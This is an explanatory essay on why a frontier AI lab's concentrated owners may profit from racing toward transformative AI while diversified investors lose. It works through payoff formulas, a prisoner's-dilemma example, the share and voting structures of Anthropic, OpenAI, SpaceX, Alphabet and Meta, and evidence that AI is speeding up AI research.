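# Why racing to transformative AI can pay one lab's owners and not a diversified investor

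## Why would one lab's owners and a diversified investor want different things?

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable general AI models. American examples include Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the AI arms of Google and Meta. These labs compete to reach transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Racing means going faster, or spending less on safety, than the labs would if they decided together. The usual worry about racing is that it makes a catastrophe more likely, where a catastrophe is a disaster caused by AI that destroys the value of every lab and of most other assets.

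What else they own may partly explain why a lab's owners would accept racing, even though a catastrophe would ruin them along with everybody else. A founder whose fortune is mostly one lab's stock gains a great deal if that lab builds transformative AI first. A pension fund that owns an equal percentage of every lab gains the same amount whichever lab is first, and it also owns part of the wider economy, which a catastrophe would wreck.

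### Shares, votes and portfolios

A share gives its holder a proportional claim on the profits that a company pays out and, usually, one vote on matters such as who sits on the board. A company can separate votes from profits through a dual-class structure, in which one kind of share carries more votes than another. Founders usually keep the kind with more votes. Under the plan in SpaceX's filing to go public, Class B shares carry ten votes each and Class A shares one, and Elon Musk will own most of Class B (Reuters, *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX*, 2026). Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta also have more than one class of share. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that about 10% of the American firms that went public in 2000 had unequal votes, against about 35% in 2025, and that the recent wave of dual-class firms consists mostly of founder-led technology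 firms.

The people who get a lab's profits may not be the people who run it. A controller is a person or body that has enough votes or board seats to decide what a lab does, however much of the profit that controller gets.

Diversification means spreading money over many assets so that the failure of any one does little damage. An index fund diversifies very broadly by buying every company in a market index. Here, a diversified investor means someone who holds similar stakes in all the labs and owns many other assets. A concentrated owner is a person or fund whose wealth depends mostly on one lab and who holds little or nothing in its rivals.

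The textbook reason to diversify is safety, but diversification also changes what an investor wants each company to do, because companies affect one another. Economists call an effect on people outside a transaction an externality, and pollution is the standard example. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, notes that many externalities are tiny, but large ones are among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy.

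In *Controlling Externalities*, Dharmapala and Khanna (2023) give the example of a company that is worth $110 if it pollutes and $100 if it scales back to stop polluting. The pollution costs other listed companies $12. An investor who owns only this company wants it to pollute, because $110 is more than $100. An investor who owns the same fraction of every company wants it to scale back, because $110 minus the $12 cost to other companies is only $98. A buyer with no other assets values the company at the full $110, so ownership may shift toward people who ignore the damage.

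### Where the idea comes from

The idea is about forty years old and was first applied to competition between firms. *Financial transaction costs and industrial performance* (Rotemberg, 1984), a working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management, considers shareholders who own parts of several firms in one industry. These shareholders gain little from a price war, because one firm's gains come at the expense of others they own. If managers serve these shareholders, the firms will compete less hard.

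Hansen and Lott (1996), in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers*, extended the point from prices to harms of every kind. They argued that shareholders with diversified portfolios want companies to maximise the value of the whole portfolio, rather than each maximising its own value. Each company should therefore take into account its effects on the others, which economists call internalising the externality. The argument applies whenever one company's actions change another's value, whether or not the effect works through prices, and whether the companies are competitors or sit at different stages of one supply chain.

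Legal scholars later took up the idea under the name of universal ownership, mostly with climate change in mind. *Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon, 2019) used it to challenge a basic premise of corporate law, that all shareholders want the company's profits to be as high as possible. That premise fails if many shareholders are diversified. In October 2022 a Meta shareholder brought this argument to the Delaware Court of Chancery. The complaint accused Meta's directors of maximising the company's value at the expense of diversified shareholders' other holdings, to benefit a small controlling group with concentrated stakes (quoted at length in Dharmapala and Khanna). The court dismissed the suit in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that one company.

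When firms with shared owners avoid a price war, as in Rotemberg's case, shareholders gain and customers lose. In the climate case, the firms avoid polluting, which benefits both shareholders and the public. Dharmapala and Khanna set price competition aside because of this difference. AI labs compete for customers and may also endanger everyone, so anyone arguing for shared ownership of the labs has to weigh the harm to customers from weaker competition against the benefit to the public from less danger.

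### What a race adds

In a winner-take-all contest, the first to arrive gets nearly the whole prize, which here is the part of transformative AI's value that goes to whichever lab leads. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI development as increasingly close to such a contest. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, make the milder assumption that each finishing place is worth more than the one after it.

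That alone is enough to start a "race to the bottom." Suppose one company cuts its safety spending to go faster. Its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to cut too. If they all do, they end up roughly where they started relative to one another, but with more dangerous systems. In the extreme, they keep cutting until winning is barely worth it for the winner.

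This doesn't happen with medicines, even though reaching the market early also pays there. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies bear much of the cost of their failures. Liability does less to deter companies from risking a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

When a lab speeds up, it reduces its rivals' chance at the prize and adds to a danger that they all share. Both effects hurt a diversified investor, who also owns shares in the rivals, but only the added danger hurts an owner whose money is concentrated in that lab.

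### The payoff formula

Take a holder who owns a fraction a of lab i and a fraction b of each of its rivals, and who has other wealth W. The prize is M, and lab i wins it with probability p. The risk of catastrophe starts at zero. The holder's expected wealth is then

M(ap + b(1 − p)) + W

since with probability p the holder gets a fraction a of the prize, and otherwise a fraction b of it.

Now lab i speeds up. Its chance of winning rises by Δp, and the rivals' combined chance falls by the same amount. The risk of catastrophe rises from zero to Δq, and a catastrophe leaves the holder with nothing. Expected wealth becomes

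(1 − Δq) · [M(a(p + Δp) + b(1 − p − Δp)) + W]

Subtract the old figure from the new one and rearrange. Speeding up pays the holder if

(a − b) · M · Δp · (1 − Δq) > Δq · [M(ap + b(1 − p)) + W]

The left side is the gain from better odds. Every point of probability that lab i gains comes from a rival, so the holder gains a on it and loses b, and the net gain is proportional to a − b. This gain is multiplied by 1 − Δq because the prize has value only if no catastrophe happens. The right side is the added risk multiplied by the holder's total expected wealth, which is the expected stake in the labs plus all other wealth.

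When a = b, the left side is zero however large the prize is and however much the odds improve, because the investor's gain on one lab is offset by an equal loss on the others. The right side is positive whenever speed adds any risk. Within this formula, an investor with equal stakes in every lab therefore has nothing to gain from one of them getting ahead.

Most real holders fall in between, and the ratio b/a measures where. This ratio, called the rival weight (λ), is the weight a decision-maker gives to a dollar of a rival lab's value relative to a dollar of its own lab's. λ is 0 for a purely concentrated owner and 1 for a fully diversified one.

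The formula covers one decision by one lab. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the same two forces when labs respond to one another. Each lab keeps its better odds of winning but bears only its own part of the added hazard.

### A founder and a fund

The numbers in this example are made up to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates. Three evenly matched labs are competing for a $10 trillion prize, so each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one lab speeds up, its chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points, half taken from each rival, and the risk of catastrophe rises by 1 percentage point.

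A founder owns 10% of one lab, none of the other two, and $100 billion of other assets. If only the founder's lab speeds up, its better odds are worth 10% × $10 trillion × 5% × 99%, or $49.5 billion, to the founder. The founder also takes on a 1% chance of losing everything. Since the founder's expected stake is $333 billion and the other assets are $100 billion, the expected loss is about $4.3 billion. On average, the founder comes out about $45 billion ahead.

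A fund owns 10% of each of the three labs and $1 trillion of other assets. It will collect $1 trillion of the prize whichever lab wins, so one lab's better odds are worth nothing to it. A 1% chance of losing the full $2 trillion is an expected loss of $20 billion.

So the same decision is worth $45 billion to one holder and -$20 billion to another, though both own 10% of the lab that makes it.

The rivals have founders too. If all three labs speed up, each is back to a one-in-three chance and the risk is now 3 points. The founder has lost about $13 billion compared with nobody speeding up, and the fund has lost $60 billion. No holder of any kind has gained. Yet the founder's best choice is still to speed up, as the founder's expected wealth in each case shows:

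| What the two rivals do | Founder's lab holds back | Founder's lab speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | $433.3 billion | $478.5 billion |
| One speeds up | $404.3 billion | $449.2 billion |
| Both speed up | $375.7 billion | $420.3 billion |

In every row, speeding up is worth about $45 billion more than holding back. In the bottom row, where both rivals speed up, a founder who holds back cuts the lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to 28.3% and still faces the 2 percentage points of risk that the rivals have added.

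This is the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, and defines it by the order of its payoffs. A player must do best by defecting alone, second best when everyone cooperates, third best when everyone defects, and worst by cooperating alone. The founder's payoffs follow that order, at $478.5 billion, $433.3 billion, $420.3 billion and $375.7 billion, though the founder has two rivals instead of one.

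All three labs speeding up is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can do better by changing only their own move. The founder would prefer that everyone slow down, but would lose about $45 billion by being the first to do so.

By contrast, each lab's step costs the fund $20 billion whatever the other labs do. The fund would therefore want any one of its labs to hold back even if the other two raced, and it doesn't need a promise that the others will hold back too.

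The incentive to defect can be weaker when the game is repeated. In 1950 Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the players did not always defect. John Nash commented that a repeated game is a different game, since a player can respond to a defection in a later round. Labs also compete repeatedly, with each new model. But if reaching transformative AI makes one lab's lead decisive, only the last round may matter. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once.

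### How much risk would stop the founder?

In the example, each lab that speeds up adds 1 point of risk. If both rivals hold back, the founder gains from speeding up as long as it adds less than about 10.3 points. If both rivals are already racing and the three labs' risks add up, the limit is slightly lower, at about 9.4 points.

Those are high limits. If each lab that speeds up adds 9 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, that chance reaches 27% when all three do. The founder's expected wealth then falls from $433 billion to $316 billion, and the fund loses $540 billion. A founder who stopped alone would have about $314 billion, so continuing is still slightly better for the founder.

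For an owner with no stake in the rivals the limit has a simple form. Call c the fraction of the owner's expected wealth that lies in the lab. Speeding up alone pays as long as

Δq / (1 − Δq) < c · Δp / p

The founder has c = 77%, and the lab's odds rise by 15%, from 33.3% to 38.3%, which gives the limit of 10.3 points. If every dollar were in the lab, the limit would be 13 points. The size of the prize would then not matter, because an owner with nothing else to lose compares only the probabilities.

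More surprisingly, owning unrelated assets does little to discourage a founder from racing. A founder with 10% of their wealth in the lab and none in its rivals would still speed up if doing so added less than about 1.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The other assets give the founder more to lose in a catastrophe, but they don't reduce the gain from winning, as stakes in rivals would.

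The stakes in rival labs have to be fairly large, though. Suppose the fund kept its 10% of one lab and its $1 trillion of other assets but held less of the other two labs. It would still want the first lab to speed up unless it held at least about 6.4% of each rival, a λ of 0.64. In an example from Dharmapala and Khanna, a controller owns 60% of a company and 7% of each of ten others. Her company can spend $110 to prevent $1,000 of total damage to the ten. She would bear $66 of the expense or $70 of the damage, so she has the company pay. A λ of about 0.12 is enough there because the damage is about nine times the cost of preventing it. In the AI example, the added risk is small and the prize is enormous, so it takes much more overlap to change an owner's mind.

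### What the argument takes for granted

The argument depends on four uncertain assumptions: the leader gets a large prize, risk rises with speed, the owners' interests determine what a lab does, and those owners hold concentrated stakes.

If the prize were $1 trillion and everything else stayed the same, the founder would accept up to about 3.6 points of added risk instead of 10.3. If there were no prize for leading, the founder would have no reason to race. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that leading in AI may bring no such prize, since late entrants in other industries have often done better than pioneers by copying their research and learning from their mistakes. They also point out that the race may have no end point, in which case labs would be competing to stay ahead.

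The assumption that risk rises with speed is more widely shared. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the standard reasons. Building AGI (artificial general intelligence) without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, and a race both shortens the time for safety research and draws resources away from it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* treats the same trade-off as a budget, in which a firm cannot put the same resources into both speed and safety. There are exceptions, though. In Gan's model, going slower increases risk if the danger comes only from having powerful systems in use, at a steady rate per month, because it adds months of exposure. The formula also holds the prize fixed and ignores what a diversified investor could gain, perhaps substantially, if AI's benefits came sooner.

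The calculation also counts only money. Most of the catastrophes people worry about would kill the founder or the founder's family, and we shouldn't expect a person to treat that as equivalent to losing $433 billion. Askell and colleagues treat companies as purely profit-seeking in much of their analysis, though they say they don't find this assumption plausible. They call it a kind of worst case and warn that treating companies as purely profit-seeking can help make them so.

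A lab's decisions depend partly on who holds the votes. If they followed the interests of the average dollar invested, a few large diversified funds could slow the lab down. If one person holds the votes, that person's portfolio matters instead. Dharmapala and Khanna give an example in which, unexpectedly, unequal voting rights can lead to restraint. A founder owns half of a company that has an even chance of being worth nothing. If it succeeds, it is worth 12 when run aggressively and 10 when run with restraint, but running it aggressively costs the rest of the market 2. A founder who keeps the stake runs the company aggressively, because half of 12 is more than half of 10. Under one share, one vote, the founder could diversify only by giving up control. With dual-class shares, the founder can sell the rights to the profits, invest the money across the market, and keep the votes. Investors'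 groups have good reasons to dislike unequal votes, but here they would let the founder keep control while having a financial reason to avoid harming other companies. Total shareholder wealth, counting the company at its expected value, is 1,005 with restraint and 1,004 without it.

Founders rarely use this opportunity. Dharmapala and Khanna studied 24 large technology firms with an identifiable controlling shareholder and measured "controller wealth concentration", the fraction of that person's wealth held in the firm's own stock, which is similar to c in the formula above. It averaged 65%, even though the controllers owned on average only 14% of their companies. For the controllers of Amazon and Facebook, it was over 90%. The average was 65% at firms with dual-class shares or similar arrangements and 66% at the rest. Replacing the founder's 77% with 65% in the formula, with the same odds,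 lowers the limit only from 10.3 points to 8.9.

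## Who owns the frontier labs, and how much do their owners overlap?

Dharmapala and Khanna studied listed companies, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed in 2023. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic listed that November. Their filings show who gets the profits and who has the votes. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders know less about its owners.

### Anthropic

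*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports, citing the final prospectus, that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%. At the offer price of $83 a share, those stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Lichtenberg's earlier article, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), reports that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion. Together they own about 12.6% of the company. Amazon and Google both sell their own AI models, and each has a larger claim on Anthropic's profits than all its founders combined.

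Amazon still holds loans to Anthropic that it can exchange for shares, and exchanging all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%.

These percentages count only existing shares. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) lists another 2.8 billion shares that Anthropic has promised through stock options and restricted stock units, which companies mostly grant to staff. Including those shares and Amazon's notes lowers the founders' stake from 12.6% to a little over 9%.

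The votes follow a different pattern. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that a company files before it lists, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Who has it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
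| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The founders therefore win any general vote on which they agree. If they can't reach a majority among themselves, the Class F share's votes are split the same way as the Class A votes. The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it.

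The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outside trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It has five seats, including one held by Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and one that was empty in late October. The trust elects most of the directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, because together with the employees they can overrule the trust. If enough founders leave, the trust takes over.

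For a trustee with no stake in Anthropic or its rivals, a and b in the payoff formula are both zero. This leaves λ undefined, but the left side of the formula is zero, as it is for a fund with equal stakes in every lab. The trustee gains nothing from Anthropic's lead and still has other wealth to lose in a catastrophe. The founders, by contrast, each have about $20 billion at stake in that one company.

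The Class F share would let the founders change that without losing control. According to Lichtenberg, a co-founder can give away 98% of their Anthropic shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. The founder in Dharmapala and Khanna's example of restraint also kept control while giving up stock, but did so by selling the stock and buying the rest of the market. Anthropic's co-founders have instead pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which shrinks their stake in Anthropic but doesn't add a stake in OpenAI or Google. A founder who values the charity's money as highly as their own has as much reason as before to want Anthropic to win.

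### OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI and appoints its board, though Microsoft owns slightly more of the equity. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts the foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, which leaves about 47% for employees and all other investors.

Those percentages are more than a year old. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026), traces Microsoft's 27% to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when the stake was worth about $135 billion. OpenAI has sold new shares since then, and each sale shrinks the percentages of holders who don't buy. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) describes one sale that would have shrunk them very little, since $11 billion is less than 1% of the valuation. But OpenAI also raised money earlier in 2026, so Microsoft's current share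 is probably a few percentage points below 27%.

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, but its portfolio seems closer to a founder's than to a diversified investor's. At the end of 2025 it had $140.2 billion of OpenAI stock and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The headline of Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) gives the same total for the whole charity, so nearly all its wealth seems to be in OpenAI. In purely financial terms, the foundation is a concentrated owner with a λ close to 0. Its directors may have other duties and motives, but they have no financial reason to let a rival lead.

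### Labs inside larger companies

xAI first merged with the social network X, and SpaceX then bought the combined firm. Elon Musk controls it through the ten-vote Class B shares. Under SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), the holders of Class B also elect a majority of the board by themselves.

Musk's share of SpaceX's profits is harder to state than his share of the votes, because it depends on which shares are counted. InternetUA's *Маск володіє 48,4% SpaceX* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that he had 48.4% of the company and more than 82% of the votes at the end of June. The 48.4% covers 6.42 billion shares. Trusts that he runs hold 4.77 billion. Another 1.3 billion are restricted shares, which usually become the holder's outright only after certain conditions are met, and 350 million are shares he could buy with stock options. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the third quarter,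 gives 13.58 billion shares outstanding in October. The trusts' shares are 35% of that total, or 45% with the restricted shares included. On any of these counts, Musk has a far larger economic stake than Anthropic's founders, and more votes.

Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had about 6% of its shares in 2025 and just over half of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg had about 13% of Meta's shares and 61% of its votes.

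Nobody can buy shares in Google DeepMind alone. An investor must also buy Google's search engine, YouTube and a cloud business, and an investor in xAI must also buy a rocket business. Only part of their investment is therefore a stake in the AI race. Suppose a person has all their wealth in Alphabet, and AI makes up 30% of Alphabet's value. With the odds from the founder's example, this owner would accept up to about 4.3 percentage points of added risk, compared with 13 for an owner with all their wealth in a pure AI company.

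Dilution may change the owner's limit less than this calculation suggests. The calculation assumes that Alphabet's search business would keep its value whichever lab wins. If people stopped using Google's search engine because a rival had better AI, Alphabet's owners would lose that business as well as the race. Their true stake in the race would then be much more than 30%, and the owner's limit would move back toward 13 points.

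Most of these portfolios hold no stake in Chinese labs. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded. Company records from early 2025 showed Liang controlling about 84% of DeepSeek, which had then taken no outside venture money. A pension fund with equal stakes in every American lab would still own none of DeepSeek, and would lose if DeepSeek reached transformative AI first.

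### Counting shared investors

Using PitchBook data, WIRED found in June 2026 that about 90 investors had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. They made up about 42% of OpenAI's backers and a third of Anthropic's, which implies that OpenAI had about 215 backers and Anthropic about 270, and that a little under a quarter of those who had backed at least one of the labs had backed both. In September the New York Times counted at least 95 investors in both labs. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 30 with money in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Investors backed both labs even though OpenAI had asked its investors in 2024 not to back rivals.

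The counts can be too low or too high. PitchBook, a commercial database of private deals, relies largely on announcements, filings and what investors choose to report. It can miss someone who bought in through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold one investment, and it can keep listing a backer who has sold. The SpaceX figures need particular care because many of its investors bought a rocket company years before it owned a frontier lab. None of the three counts covers the people who have bought Anthropic's stock since it listed.

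The larger problem, which better data wouldn't fix, is that a count of shared investors gives each one the same weight. Microsoft, for example, was one of seven companies that agreed to buy a combined $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock alongside the public offering. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), which leaves $6 billion for Microsoft and the other four. Even if Microsoft had bought all of that, it would have gained only about 0.5% of Anthropic. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, so its λ toward Anthropic would be 0.02, ignoring any Anthropic stock it bought earlier. The count would include Microsoft as an investor in both labs, even though Microsoft would gain about fifty times as much from a dollar added to OpenAI's value as from a dollar added to Anthropic's.

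A second difficulty is that there are more than two frontier labs. Suppose a fund owns 1% of OpenAI, 1% of Anthropic and nothing of Google, Meta or SpaceX. If OpenAI speeds up and takes its extra chance of winning equally from the other four, only a quarter of the rivals' loss falls on a lab the fund partly owns, so its λ is 0.25. A 1% stake in SpaceX would raise λ to 0.5, still below the 0.64 or so that the fund in the earlier example needed to prefer restraint. A fund with more outside wealth would need less.

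Some shared investors also make money from the race itself. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC all joined Anthropic's private placement, and all sell chips or parts that AI companies use. A pension fund with equal stakes in the labs gains nothing from a faster race between them, but a chip supplier with the same stakes sells more when every lab hurries to build data centres. The supplier may therefore want the labs to race even though it doesn't care which one wins. λ doesn't capture this incentive because it compares one lab's value with another's and leaves out suppliers' sales.

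Contracts also tie the labs together. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, however much it uses. It also has a contract to buy computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That is $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025. Musk therefore has a lot to lose if Anthropic fails but little to gain if it wins, because the payments don't rise with Anthropic's profits. Marketplace fees are closer to a share in Anthropic's success, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep a cut of each sale made through their cloud marketplaces. Those sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

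Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, calls the big technology companies' stakes "clear hedges" on their own AI work. A hedge is a bet that pays off when another bet fails, and how much it reduces the loss depends on the size of the stake.

### Estimating λ for real holders

The payoff formula was for a holder with the same stake in every rival. Real holders' stakes vary, so b becomes the average of their stakes in the rivals. The estimates here cover five American labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta) and assume that a lab that speeds up takes its extra chance of winning equally from the other four. They leave out DeepSeek, and including it would lower every figure for an American investor by a fifth.

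An Anthropic co-founder owns 240 million of about 13.3 billion shares, or 1.8%. The filings don't show the founders' other investments, so suppose this one also has $1 billion in an index fund of the whole American stock market, which is worth very roughly $70 trillion. That fund gives the founder 0.0014% of each listed rival and none of OpenAI, for an average of 0.0011% across the rivals. Dividing that average by the founder's 1.8% of Anthropic gives a λ of about 0.0006. If the founder gave away 80% of the Anthropic stock and kept the index fund, λ would rise only to 0.003. Diversified savings of this size are far too small, next to a founder's stake, to give the founder a meaningful financial interest in a rival's success.

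The result is much the same for an employee. Suppose someone at OpenAI has $5 million of its stock and $1 million in the same index fund. The stock is 0.0004% of a company worth $1.25 trillion, and their share of the index fund holds about 0.0000014% of each listed rival, so λ is about 0.004. This employee is also badly diversified by the usual standards of personal finance, with 83% of their savings in one company, but unlike the founder has almost no influence over what it does.

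An employee who left OpenAI with $5 million of its stock and has since earned $5 million of Anthropic stock has a λ toward OpenAI of about 1.2, using the $1.5 trillion value for Anthropic that Fortune reported at the offering. λ is above 1 because $5 million buys a larger fraction of OpenAI, the less valuable company, so the employee would gain slightly more if OpenAI won the prize than if Anthropic did. Averaged over all four rivals, however, the employee's λ is only 0.3.

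An index fund comes closest to the formula's diversified investor, but the match is imperfect because index funds generally weight companies by their freely traded shares, leaving out those of founders and other long-term holders. The table assumes a fund that owns 1% of the freely traded shares of each lab or its parent. For SpaceX, it counts all the Class A shares outside Musk's trusts as freely traded. For Anthropic, it counts only the roughly 980 million shares sold in the offering, since most other holders can't sell yet.

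| Company | Part that trades freely | Fund's stake | Average stake in the four rivals | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 94% | 0.94% | 0.37% | 0.40 |
| Meta | 87% | 0.87% | 0.39% | 0.45 |
| SpaceX | 54% | 0.54% | 0.47% | 0.86 |
| Anthropic | 7% | 0.07% | 0.59% | 8 |
| OpenAI | 0% | none | 0.61% | no value |

The same fund therefore has different incentives at each company. It has some reason to want Alphabet's lab ahead, because it owns more of Alphabet than of the average rival. At Anthropic, where its λ is 8, it would gain if Anthropic slowed down and Google or Meta won instead, even if slowing did nothing for safety. This imbalance should shrink as Anthropic's other shareholders become free to sell. If all the stock not held by Amazon, Google and the founders came onto the market, the fund's λ at Anthropic would fall to about 1.

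Under the earlier made-up odds, an index fund would want Google DeepMind to hold back, even though a λ of 0.40 at Alphabet looks too low to produce restraint, because the fund also owns a great deal besides AI. In that example the prize is $10 trillion, and speeding up adds 5 points to a lab's chance of winning it and 1 point to the risk of losing everything. Suppose the five labs start with equal chances. If Alphabet speeds up, the fund gains about $2.8 billion on average because its stake there is larger than in the other labs. But its expected share of the prize is about $49 billion and its other shares are worth around $600 billion, so an added 1% chance of losing everything costs it about $6.5 billion.

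It can't make that happen through its votes. Page and Brin can outvote every other shareholder at Alphabet, as Zuckerberg can at Meta and Musk can at SpaceX. Anthropic tells buyers of its Class A shares that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote.

Google is the clearest case of a company that both runs a frontier lab and owns a substantial part of another. It owns all of Google DeepMind and 13.4% of Anthropic, so its λ toward Anthropic is 0.134. When Alphabet decides how fast Google DeepMind should go, it therefore bears about 13 cents of each dollar Anthropic loses and none of OpenAI's losses. The ratio is the same for Page and Brin, since every Alphabet share carries both stakes in the same proportion. Google also bought into SpaceX in 2015, and any stock it has kept gives it a small interest in xAI. Excluding that interest, Google's average λ across its four rivals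 is about 0.03.

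## How much of the gains would the first lab to arrive take?

The founder in the first example gained about $45 billion from speeding up because the winning lab got the whole $10 trillion and its two rivals got nothing. If the losers also end up with valuable businesses, $10 trillion is the value of the whole industry, and the prize for leading is only the difference between a leader's share and a follower's.

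Suppose the industry is worth V, the leader takes a share s of it, and the other n − 1 labs split the rest equally. The prize is then

M = V · (s − (1 − s)/(n − 1))

People often confuse the claim that AI will be worth a great deal (a large V) with the claim that the first lab will hold most of that value (a large s). If three labs always end up with a third each, no matter which arrives first, the prize for arriving first is zero even if V is $100 trillion.

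The table shows how much added risk the founder would accept as the leader's share falls, using the earlier example of three labs and a V of $10 trillion.

| Leader's share | Each follower's share | Prize for leading | Most added risk the founder accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $10 trillion | 10.3 points |
| 80% | 10% | $7 trillion | 7.5 points |
| 60% | 20% | $4 trillion | 4.4 points |
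| 40% | 30% | $1 trillion | 1.1 points |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | none | none |

What a lab earns even if it comes second affects the founder just as other wealth does. The most risk the founder would accept falls as the prize shrinks, but the founder would keep racing even if the prize were far from winner-take-all. In the example, each lab that speeds up adds 1 point of risk, and the founder would accept that as long as the leader took more than about 39% of the industry. This figure holds fixed how much speeding up improves a lab's odds, which models of the race treat as a separate parameter. A fund with equal stakes in all three labs collects the same amount whatever the leader's share, s.

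### AI that speeds up AI research

The main reason to expect a large s is that AI now does part of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls it "closing the loop" when AI agents build and train the next model themselves.

AI that speeds up a lab's research would widen a small lead in ability, but would not by itself lengthen the follower's delay. Suppose two labs follow the same path, one of them three months behind, and a lab's pace doubles once its models reach a certain level. The leader reaches that level first and, over the next three months, makes as much progress as it used to make in six. Then the follower reaches the same level and doubles its pace too. It is now behind by six months of progress at the old pace, but it still reaches each milestone three months after the leader. The delay stays the same under any acceleration that depends only on a lab's own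 models. At ten times the old pace, a three-month delay would be equivalent to two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

For the lead to be decisive, the leader has to use those three months to keep the follower from arriving or to make arriving second worthless. It might buy most of the available chips or sign most customers to contracts they can't easily leave. The acceleration also has to be strong enough to open a wide gap.

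In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips. The product of three numbers has to exceed 1: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI improves, and how much AI improves when algorithms do. They put the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring AI on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

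Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point gain in a model's capability score raises engineers' productivity by 9%. Models gained 16 points between early 2025 and mid-2026, and by the end of that period Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but also that the return per point is rising. They write that if the acceleration took off, small differences in technical skill between labs could lead to large differences in ability and power.

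Newer evidence points to a faster pace. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, that AI assistance probably accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that there is no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models.

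Researchers must work far more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress, because progress also depends on chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the necessary speedup at very roughly tenfold and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold. By Cunningham and colleagues' method, a rise from fourfold to twelvefold would clear the 15% threshold if models gained fewer than about seven points on the index in the meantime. But the fourfold and twelvefold figures are both self-reports, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

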